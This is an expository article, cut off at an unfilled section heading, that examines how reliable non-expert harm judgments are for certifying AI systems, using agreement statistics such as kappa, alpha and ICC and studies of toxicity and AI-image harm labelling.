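# How reliable are non-expert harm judgments as a basis for certifying AI systems?

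## What would a lay panel certify, and how is its reliability measured?

AI systems are usually audited by specialists, but some researchers propose giving part of the work to people without AI expertise, such as patients, parents, teachers, or anyone else who uses a system or is affected by its decisions. In such a *participatory audit*, participants examine the whole system rather than only rating single outputs. A project led from Glasgow released a free tool for these audits in February 2026. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), the audited application passes or fails on criteria that each participant sets. In *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) hope that the project will influence new schemes of *certification*, a formal statement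 by an independent body that something meets stated requirements.

A lay panel's verdict might have been different with other participants, or with the same ones a month later. Even if the verdict stayed the same each time, it could still be wrong.

Suppose a health service offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and wants it certified. The certifier draws 100 of the chatbot's answers and asks patients to mark each one as harmful or safe, where "harmful" covers everything from a missing warning to a dangerous dose. The chatbot passes if at most 25 of the answers are harmful. One patient marks 10 answers as harmful, and another marks the same 10 and 30 more. The chatbot would pass on the first patient's judgments and fail on the second's, though both read every answer with care. The certifier has to combine their judgments, and perhaps those of ten other patients,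 into a single decision to pass or fail the chatbot.

Each mark on a sheet is a *harm judgment*, a person's rating of whether an AI system's output or effect is harmful, or how harmful it is. The patients are *lay raters* because they have no professional expertise in AI or medicine. They form a *lay panel* once the certifier combines their judgments into a single verdict.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, separates several steps that everyday speech runs together. An *audit* gathers information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to define those requirements before the audit starts, so "harmful" needs a written definition before patients rate anything. After the audit comes a decision, and then a statement that the object has met the requirements.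 That statement counts as certification only if it comes from a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Patients who use the chatbot have a user interest, so under these definitions they cannot issue the certificate, however skilled they are. The certifier can still weigh their ratings as evidence.

### Three jobs for a panel

A panel could find harms, rate how severe they are, or give the verdict. These jobs differ in how much agreement they need.

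A panel needs hardly any agreement among its members to find harms. If one patient in twelve notices that the chatbot never asks whether the user is pregnant, the certifier can check whether that is true, regardless of how many of the others missed it. A panel whose members all noticed the same things would be poor for this purpose, since one member would have been enough.

Rating severity requires more agreement, because raters must put the harms in roughly the same order for the certifier to know what to deal with first. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues had lay participants rate the likelihood and impact of seven possible harms from a Scottish system that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources clearly ranked highest, but the other six harms were rated so closely that small differences between raters could change their order.

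A verdict is the most demanding thing to ask of a lay panel, because the panel must place the system on one side of a threshold. *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (University of Glasgow, 2026) reports that lay auditors in the Glasgow-led project felt constrained by the choice between pass and fail and suggested a third option. A third option would let auditors record real ambiguity, but the certifier would then have to justify two thresholds instead of one.

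### A panel can agree and be wrong

*Reliability* is how consistent repeated judgments of the same thing are. *Validity* is how well a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, which here is actual harm. Suppose one of the chatbot's answers recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller in calm, friendly language. None of the twelve patients knows the correct dose, and they all mark the answer as safe. Their judgment is wrong, even though they agree perfectly and a second panel of patients would probably agree with them.

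Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. They found that teams rely on agreement between raters as their main sign of quality, partly because it is easy to calculate, and they argue against treating it as evidence of validity. Raters can agree because they misread a concept in the same way, share a flawed assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction alike. Several interviewees knew this but still pursued high agreement because they felt outsiders would not accept their labels without it.

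A panel's ratings can be reliable without having been shown to be valid, as research on machine-written summaries illustrates. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 automatic systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence. Both panels were consistent. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would mean that a second panel of the same kind would reproduce the averages exactly. Yet the two panels' averages were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072 across the four qualities.

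Narayanan then found that the source article explained 11 to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, while the system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, no more than chance would produce. The system explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores. Using the crowd panel to approve or reject the 16 systems would therefore have meant relying on stable scores that contained almost no information about the systems. The comparison does not prove that the experts were right. It also does not show that expertise caused the difference, because the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone.

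Poor reliability limits validity. If the raters' errors are random, the correlation between a panel's average and any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of the panel's reliability. The maximum correlation is 0.89 at a reliability of 0.79, and 0.5 at a reliability of 0.25. A certifier therefore needs evidence that the panel is consistent and separate evidence that its ratings correspond to actual harm.

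The certifier can also choose what to repeat. It can show the same patient the same answers some weeks later, which measures *test-retest agreement*, compare patients with one another, or recruit a fresh panel. Researchers nearly always compare raters with one another. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported test-retest agreement. For a certificate, a fresh panel is the most informative repeat, because an applicant who fails will want to know whether other patients would have approved the chatbot.

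### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. But raters can agree without reading anything. If two patients each mark a random fifth of the answers as unsafe, they will agree on most answers, because most will be labeled safe by both.

*Chance-corrected agreement* takes this into account. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known version, Cohen's kappa, in 1960:

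kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Negative values are possible but rare, and mean that raters agree less often than chance would predict.

Suppose two patients judge the chatbot's 100 answers. They agree that 10 are harmful and 70 are safe. They disagree on the other 20, of which the first patient marks 10 as harmful and the second marks the other 10 as harmful.

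- Observed agreement is (10 + 70) / 100 = 0.80.
- Each patient has marked 20 answers as harmful and 80 as safe. If both had scattered their marks at random, they would both say "harmful" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the answers and both say "safe" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.68.
- Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

So 80% agreement amounts to a little over a third of the distance between chance and perfection.

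Kappa can also be calculated from disagreement. The patients disagreed on 0.20 of the answers and would have disagreed on 0.32 by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.32, which is again 0.375. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) write kappa this way, in a form that is easy to extend. *Krippendorff's alpha* is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it handles any number of raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. On a numerical severity scale, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference, so a 1 and a 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 1 and a 2. *Fleiss' kappa* is a related statistic for several raters who sort items into categories.

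These statistics differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater gives each label, while Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha pool everyone's ratings and treat the raters as interchangeable. The two patients from the opening case marked 10 and 40 of the 100 answers and agreed on 70. Using their separate rates, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.58, and Cohen's kappa is 0.29. With pooled ratings, each patient counts as marking 25, chance agreement is 0.625, and the result drops to 0.20. Pooling therefore lowers the score when raters differ in *strictness*, their general tendency to call things harmful regardless of the item. That seems right for a panel of volunteers whom the certifier could swap for others.

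### When harm is rare

Chance correction gives results that look absurd when most items get the same label, as they would with a decent chatbot, whose answers are mostly harmless. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a batch of 100 posts, one of which is hate speech. One annotator finds it, and the other marks all 100 as acceptable, so they agree on 99% of the posts. Chance agreement is also 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the numerator of the formula is zero, and so is kappa.

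For this reason, Nkemelu and colleagues measured their annotators' reliability by percentage agreement. Eight Burmese speakers labelled Facebook posts in pairs before Myanmar's 2020 election and discussed their disagreements after each batch. Over four rounds, their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%. But the number of posts they called hateful fell sharply over the same rounds, from between 10 and 76 per hundred, depending on the annotator, to between 0 and 12. Those counts imply that chance agreement rose from about 59% in the first round to about 90% in the last, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have risen only from roughly 0.24 to roughly 0.31. The annotators may well have learned something, but most of the rise in percentage agreement came from all of them labelling fewer posts as hateful.

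The pattern appears wherever one label dominates. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether each language model gave the same verdict on a chatbot answer in English and in five translations. On advice in fields such as finance, one model gave the same safety label 98.67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. On whether the chatbot had refused to answer, the same model was 99.89% consistent, with an alpha of 0.00. They recommend reporting raw consistency and alpha together, and count a judge as consistent only where both are high.

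*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether a low kappa in such data is a defect. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa derives chance agreement from all the ratings, as though every one had been a guess. Helena Kraemer and colleagues answer that any measure has trouble reaching high reliability when the things it measures are nearly all alike. With two labels, Gwet's own statistic, AC1, sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items marked harmful, so chance agreement is small when one label dominates. The two statistics differed widely in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where pairs of scientists judged whether 568 comments by human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed on 84.7%, which gave a kappa of 0.12, conventionally "slight", and an AC1 of 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect".

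The table below gives the statistics for the three pairs of raters discussed so far. The last column shows the share of all "harmful" marks that the other rater matched. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a review of how clinicians read fetal heart traces, describes this kind of figure as specific agreement.

| Two raters, 100 items | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 | Agreement on "harmful" |
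|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark 20, with 10 in common | 80% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 50% |
| One marks 10, the other the same 10 and 30 more | 70% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 40% |
| One marks 1, the other none | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0% |

Kraemer's position is the stronger one for certification. The high AC1 in the bottom row correctly predicts that two raters will mostly give the same label. But a certifier needs to know whether raters can tell a harmful answer from a safe one, and the only harmful item was missed by one of the two raters. The data therefore provide almost no evidence of that ability, and a kappa of zero fairly reflects this. Agreement on "harmful" is easier to explain to an applicant than kappa and harder to misread.

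The safer the AI system, therefore, the less a certifier can learn about the panel from the system's outputs. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a health-care checklist to 20 records. On five items in one part of the checklist, every rater gave the same answer every time, so there was no variation from which to estimate kappa. On another item, agreement was 97% but kappa was 0.027. If twelve patients find all 100 answers safe, the chatbot may be excellent or the patients may be unable to recognise its mistakes, and no agreement statistic can distinguish these possibilities. To test whether the patients can recognise harm, the certifier would have to include some answers that it already knows to be harmful.

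### Ranking and level

When raters score answers on a numerical scale, researchers often report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a harm panel, the variance of interest is the variance in how harmful the answers really are. The rest comes from the raters, either as steady differences in strictness or as noise.

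The ICC has versions that treat strictness differently, and a small example shows how much that matters. Two patients score three answers for severity from 1 to 5. The first gives 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives 3, 4 and 5. The second patient is always two points harsher, so the order and spacing of the answers are the same. The variance between answers is 1 (the variance of 1, 2 and 3), the variance between raters is 2 (the variance of their averages, 2 and 4), and there is no noise.

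- The *consistency* ICC leaves strictness out of the total: 1 / 1 = 1.
- The *absolute agreement* ICC includes it: 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33.

If the certifier passes any chatbot with an average severity below 3, the first patient's average of 2 leads to a pass and the second's average of 4 to a fail, even though the consistency score is perfect. Liljequist and colleagues treat a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value as the sign that raters differ systematically, and advise reporting both values when they do.

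Agreement on ranking is enough for some purposes. If one panel compares two versions of the chatbot, its strictness affects both equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But a pass mark is a fixed point on the scale, and different panels will judge different applicants. A company whose chatbot is assigned a strict panel can fail with a product that another panel would have passed. Larger panels average out some of the differences in strictness. A certifier could also have every panel score the same reference answers and adjust the pass mark to the result, provided that each panel is as strict with the reference answers as with the rest.

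Like kappa, the ICC can understate agreement when the material is uniform. If all the answers are about equally harmful, the variance between them is small, and even slight noise in the ratings will lower the ratio. Most of the seven Scottish harms were rated close together, so participants could be within half a point of one another and still produce a poor ICC.

Item-by-item statistics can also mislead about whether raters would reach the same verdict. The two patients in the worked example each marked 20 answers as harmful, so both would pass the chatbot under a limit of 25, although they shared only half of their marks. If instead one patient marked 24 answers and another marked the same 24 plus three more, their kappa would be 0.92, which most readers would call excellent, but the first would pass the chatbot and the second would fail it. A certifier who wants to know whether its verdict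 would repeat therefore has to test the verdict itself, especially for systems close to the limit.

### What counts as good enough

The most widely used scale for kappa comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". The worked example's kappa of 0.375 is therefore "fair". Wong and colleagues note that many journals have expected about 0.6. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how far surgeons agree on shoulder fractures, uses the Landis and Koch bands but calls them arbitrary.

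Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, was stricter and required at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) gives an example in which one reader accepts a kappa of 0.81 as almost perfect and another accepts an alpha of 0.79 only tentatively, although the second set of ratings may be no less reliable than the first. The ICC also has rival scales. A value of 0.45 is "poor" and 0.76 is "good" on the scale in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, but the same values are "fair" and "excellent" on the scale in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*. If a certification scheme asked for "good reliability" without naming the statistic or the scale, an applicant could choose whichever combination gave the most favorable result.

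Agreeing more often than chance is not enough to make a panel reliable. Cohen himself called it trivial to know that kappa is above zero, as *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) notes in discussing firearms examiners, whose findings can send people to prison. For that work, the paper proposes treating a kappa below 0.80 as grounds for doubt. Liljequist and colleagues likewise hold that how much reliability is enough depends on the use. By that reasoning, a panel whose verdict keeps a medical chatbot off the market would need a great deal of agreement, while very little would be enough for a panel that only proposes harms for others to check.

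Wong and colleagues think that fixed thresholds suit the conditions in which they arose, with two trained students, detailed guidelines and balanced material, but are unreasonable for crowds judging subjective matters. They propose comparing a panel with a second one that rates the same items. Their *cross-kappa* is again 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but each pair of ratings compared contains one from each panel. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the two panels' internal reliabilities shows how far the panels differ beyond the disagreement within each. If two panels of patients each have an internal reliability of 0.40 and the cross-kappa is also 0.40, the ratio is 1, and the panels are interchangeable even though their members often disagree. If the cross-kappa is 0.10, the ratio is 0.25, and the result depends heavily on which panel the certifier recruited.

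Wong and colleagues tried the method on four million judgments of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The ratio followed the noise-corrected correlation between the panels' average scores almost exactly (0.99). This suggests that the method is better at detecting when two panels rank items differently than when one panel scores higher overall. A certifier using the method would still need to apply the pass mark to each panel separately and check whether the chatbot passes both times.

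## How far do untrained raters agree about harm?

Untrained raters agree about harm more often than they would by chance, but usually not by much. In large studies of online comments and AI-generated images, Krippendorff's alpha has mostly been between about 0.15 and 0.45, well below the 0.67 he recommends as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of this evidence concerns hate speech and *toxicity*, meaning language rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a discussion, because companies and researchers needed human labels to train automatic filters. Later studies of AI outputs adopted their methods.

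### Ten years of labelling online comments

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 internet users whether each of 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 used their own idea of hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions and two groups. The researchers, who knew the definitions well, had reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets.

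Yet the two groups ranked the tweets similarly. The share of one group that called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 with the share of the other. Alpha measures how interchangeable individual raters are, and a panel's average rating can be much more stable than the individual ratings behind it.

Agreement was higher, with an alpha of 0.45, in *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), where at least ten crowdworkers judged each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Raters only had to say whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The researchers had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Raters also had to pass a ten-question test, and the researchers removed the workers, about 2%, whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%.

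*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) had the largest group of raters, 17,280 American crowdworkers. They rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on five levels from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment got five ratings, and all five were identical for only 15% of them. Raters disagreed even more about why a comment was toxic. When all five considered a comment toxic, they chose identical categories, such as insult or threat, in 0.4% of cases.

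Agreement is no higher in newer studies. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, calculated agreement on comments from the Civil Comments collection as 0.14 among the 2017 raters and between 0.20 and 0.27 in three groups from 2022. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, analysed 106,618 Instagram comments, each rated by five experienced crowdworkers on a four-level scale from "not cyberbullying" to "severe". Alpha was only 0.32, even though the raters had a written rubric with examples.

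In a small group, one strict rater can greatly reduce agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators judged whether online texts stigmatised mental illness. They agreed on 66% of items over the whole project, but on only 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

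### Generated images: the DIVE study

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied harm judgments of AI output instead of comments, as the DICES dataset had done earlier for chatbot conversations. Their dataset, DIVE, contains harm judgments on 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a written prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants tried to get harmful images from innocent-looking prompts such as "a group of typical scientists". Of the pairs, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexual imagery and 250 violence.

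The researchers recruited raters in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They aimed for equal numbers from 30 demographic groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After they dropped careless raters, 637 people and 31,980 responses remained, about 32 per pair. Each person judged roughly 50 pairs. Raters saw the prompt first and could choose whether to reveal the image. They then rated, on a five-level scale, how harmful they found the pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "unsure", select the type of harm and write a comment.

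Overall reliability was 0.24. If only the higher of each rater's two scores is counted, about 15 of the 32 raters gave a typical pair its most common score.

Demographic differences account for little of this disagreement. Raters who shared an age band and an ethnicity agreed with one another about as poorly as raters in general, with reliability ranging from 0.19 among East Asian raters aged 44 and over to 0.33 among Black raters aged 18 to 27. Women tended to give higher scores than men for harm to themselves, but the probability that a woman's score was higher than a man's was only 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57 that the Black rater's score was higher.

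Small group differences can still change individual verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and looked for images that panels from one group would usually flag while panels of everyone else passed them. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, they found 24 to 28 such images among the 450 about bias. Raters trained in safety policy had judged the same pairs for the original challenge. Measured against the lay raters' most common score, they also overlooked bias more often than sexual or violent content. Nobody had recorded the policy raters' demographics, so their training and their backgrounds are equally possible explanations.

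### What the raters wrote

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines the 5,372 comments left by the DIVE raters to find the reasons behind their scores. A third of the raters wrote no comments and 14% wrote more than 20 each, so the comments over-represent the views of people inclined to explain themselves.

Many raters judged something other than the harmfulness of the image. The instructions did not mention image quality, and some raters found distorted faces disturbing and counted that as harm, while another wrote that a similar picture was "not harmful at all". Other raters judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Two raters could therefore see the same things in a picture, hold the same views about harm, and still give different scores.

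Context also made some images harder to judge. The prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" produced an image of a man who seemed to be covered in blood. Most raters classed it as violent, but one pointed out that the liquid was paint, according to the prompt. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 raters gave sexual content as the reason for harm and 18 gave stereotyping. In their comments, raters often focused on nudity over other concerns. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to decide whether a picture contains nudity than how far it relies on a stereotype.

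Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest share concerned images that raters had classed as harmless. Many raters evidently distinguished upsetting images from harmful ones.

On average, raters in every demographic group judged the images more harmful to others than to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, Rastogi and colleagues report means of 0.85 for harm to self and 1.24 for harm to others among men, and 1.08 and 1.33 among women. The gap between men and women was 0.23 points for harm to self and 0.09 for harm to others. Between Black and White raters, the gaps were 0.43 and 0.20. A certifier who asks about harm to others will therefore get answers that depend less on who is on the panel, but the raters will be guessing how strangers would react. If the chatbot from the opening example frightens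 patients, their reports of their own fear are better evidence than their estimates of other people's.

It is less clear which question raters answer more consistently. Wang and colleagues calculated agreement scores of 0.57 for harm to self and 0.66 for harm to others, yet they describe harm to self as the more consistent.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Agreement figures depend on the material as well as on the raters, so 0.45 for the Wikipedia raters and 0.24 for the DIVE raters do not show that the first group was nearly twice as reliable. Bisharat and colleagues obtained three very different values from one set of ratings. Over all their Instagram comments, alpha was 0.32. Nearly nine in ten of those comments were not cyberbullying, and raters mostly recognised this. When the researchers kept 9,553 comments that a majority considered cyberbullying and compared only the labels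 "mild", "moderate" and "severe", alpha fell to 0.19. When they added back the "not cyberbullying" votes on those comments, it was 0.09.

Rare categories have a similar effect. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Annotators in the same project also looked for scams and adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but kappa was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were both rare and harder to recognise.

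Researchers can also choose items on which people are likely to agree. *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for hate speech detectors, contains 3,901 cases, each meant to have one clear label. Five trained annotators judged every case, and kappa was 0.93. Rastogi and colleagues instead chose pairs for DIVE from the Adversarial Nibbler collection, deliberately favouring those that had split opinion. The person who submitted the image and all five policy raters had called 44% of the pairs in that collection unsafe, but such unanimous pairs make up only 5.5% of DIVE. Raters would probably give matching scores more often on ordinary images, though alpha might not rise if few of those images were harmful.

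Definitions and procedures vary just as much. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 23 gave no definition of hate speech and about half gave no clear account of quality checks. Nine discarded the items on which raters disagreed. This variation probably helps explain why published kappas range from 0.19 to 0.982, the extremes cited in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). Simple yes-or-no schemes tend to score higher than elaborate ones. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), for example, six students reached 0.56 on a yes-or-no toxicity question after three rounds of training.

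| Source | Material | Raters | Question and instructions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 20 tweets about refugees | 56 internet users | Yes/no and 1 to 6; definition shown to 25 raters | alpha 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 115,737 Wikipedia comments | At least 10 crowdworkers per comment | Attack or no attack; entry test | alpha 0.45 |
| Bisharat and colleagues | 106,618 Instagram comments | 5 crowdworkers per comment | Four levels; rubric with examples | alpha 0.32 |
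| Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 prompt-image pairs, chosen for disagreement | About 32 lay raters per pair | Five levels; own opinion, after a tutorial | 0.24 |
| Atil and colleagues | About 11,500 texts, half of them toxic | 6 trained students | Toxic or not; detailed instructions | alpha 0.56 |
| *HateCheck* | 3,901 constructed test cases | 5 trained annotators per case | Hateful or not | kappa 0.93 |

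A certifier therefore has to measure how much its patients agree about answers from the kind of chatbot it certifies, because it cannot look up how reliable they will be.

### Which items divide raters

The best evidence comes from a pilot that Kumar and colleagues ran before their main study. Five people rated each of 800 comments, 80 from each tenth of the 0-to-1 scale used by Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity classifier. Raters agreed 90% of the time on the comments with the lowest scores and 80% of the time on those with the highest, but only 65 to 68% of the time on those scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers then drew half of their main dataset from that middle range, which is one reason so few comments in the main dataset got five identical ratings.

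Raters also agreed more about severe content in the Instagram data, although agreement was still low. Among comments for which "severe" was the most common label, all five raters chose it for 16%, compared with 5% for "moderate" and 2% for "mild".

Comments whose harm depends on something the words leave open fall in the middle. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a commenter who congratulates an opponent on "another great 'zinger'", which one reader may take as harassment and another as harmless sarcasm. Ross and colleagues mention the claim that refugees "will live off our money", an unfair generalisation that may or may not amount to hate speech. Swearing leaves less to interpret, and in all four lay groups that Dutta and colleagues compared, raters agreed more about profanity than about toxicity, though sometimes only slightly.

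Some of this disagreement would disappear if raters knew more. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) separate disagreements that shrink when raters get missing context, more time or subject knowledge from those that remain because people hold different views. For example, raters might disagree about whether a chatbot's advice to "take another tablet if the pain continues" is harmful, but telling them which tablet it is and how many the patient has already taken could settle the matter. Even with full information, they may still disagree about whether a blunt answer to a frightened patient is harmful.

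### Would agreement on the extremes be enough?

Disagreement among raters can change the verdict for some chatbots but not others. The certifier allows at most 25 harmful answers out of 100. If raters agree that 5 answers are harmful and 80 are safe but disagree about the other 15, the chatbot passes, because even a panel that marked every disputed answer as harmful would count only 20. If raters agree that 30 answers are harmful, it fails however they judge the rest. But if they agree that 15 are harmful and disagree about 20, the count could be anything from 15 to 35, and the verdict depends on how the panel judges the disputed answers.

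A certifier could therefore report the lowest and highest plausible counts and give a verdict only when both fall on the same side of the limit. The other chatbots would need closer examination, or the third outcome that lay auditors in the Glasgow-led project asked for.

This works only if the agreed answers are clear cases. Kumar and colleagues' raters still disagreed roughly a fifth of the time on the comments the classifier rated most toxic. Technical harms are a bigger problem, because patients may all agree that a dangerous dose is safe. Agreement on the extremes could be enough for insults or graphic images, which lay raters can recognise on sight, but not for errors that take medical knowledge to notice.

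### Would the same rater give the same answer again?

None of these figures shows how often a rater would contradict their own earlier answer. In 2021, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* could not identify any hate speech project that had checked raters for self-consistency. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, examined how time and the use of a second language affect raters' self-consistency in labelling hate speech. They object that most work with human labels assumes the labels are stable over time.

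The assumption matters because inconsistency within raters limits agreement between them. Suppose one patient would call a borderline chatbot answer harmful on 70% of occasions and another would on 30%. If either patient judges it twice, without remembering the first verdict, the two judgments match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A judgment from one patient matches a judgment from the other with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

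More generally, if the two patients' probabilities are *a* and *b*, their agreement with each other is lower than their average agreement with themselves by (*a* − *b*)², here 0.16. Two patients who shared either probability would still agree only 58% of the time on this answer. The original two disagree 58% of the time, with 42 percentage points coming from their own inconsistency and 16 from the difference between them. A study that asks each person only once can measure the total disagreement but can't separate these two sources.

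A certifier can reduce wavering by asking the same patients again and averaging their answers, but repetition will not remove a lasting difference of opinion. Zhang and colleagues point out that people's beliefs about toxicity develop, so a rater who reverses a judgment after a long interval may have reconsidered it rather than made a mistake. The interval before a retest therefore has to be long enough for patients to forget their answers but short enough that their views have probably not changed.

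### Wording, order and fatigue

Changing the question put to raters can change whether a system is certified. Ross and colleagues' participants who saw no definition called, on average, 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Those who saw Twitter's definition above each tweet averaged 32.6% on both questions. The rise in the share they wanted to ban was statistically significant, but the fall in the share they called hate speech could have been chance. Showing the definition did not consistently improve agreement among raters. If a chatbot's answers produced the same shares and the limit were 25%, the chatbot would pass on the banning question without the definition and fail with it.

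The choice of a single word also affects what raters look for. Before their main study, Kumar and colleagues asked people how they decide whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Profanity came up in 21% of the answers about "offensive" and 12% of those about "hateful". "Toxic" was the only term for which a noticeable share, around 10%, mentioned posts that were off-topic or unconstructive. The researchers chose "toxic" because people interpreted it most broadly, which suited a survey of opinion, but a certifier would usually want a narrower term.

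Certifiers could also ask raters about the components of harm and decide the label themselves. In a pilot with 24 annotators, *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) compared a yes-or-no question based on the Maltese criminal code with a series of more specific questions, including whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority, from which the researchers derived a yes or no. Kappa was 0.54 for the direct question and 0.69 for the derived labels. Because the annotators were few and worked in separate groups, some of the gain may come from who was in each group.

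The effects of order and fatigue are harder to quantify. Ross et al. and Kumar et al. showed their items in random order so that no item would always benefit from its position, but raters could still be influenced by what they had just seen. A rater who has just read ten violent threats may pass a mild insult that another rater, seeing it first, might reject. In the results, this looks like any other disagreement. To measure the effect, a certifier could give two halves of a panel the same answers in opposite orders.

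To limit fatigue, Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to see it and encouraged breaks. Their participants took 37 minutes on average to rate about 55 pairs, or 40 seconds each. At that pace, 100 chatbot answers would take more than an hour, and medical advice takes longer to absorb than a picture. Repeating a few early answers near the end of the session would show whether patients had become more lenient or careless.

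## How much does the verdict depend on who the raters are?

Who is on a lay panel can decide whether a system passes, even though a rater's age, gender or ethnicity is a poor guide to how that person will rate. Some researchers find that groups differ in what they call harmful, while others find that group membership explains almost none of the disagreement among raters. These findings are compatible because the difference between two groups' average ratings can be tiny compared with the disagreement among individuals, yet large enough that one average passes the system and the other fails it.

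### Evidence that identity matters

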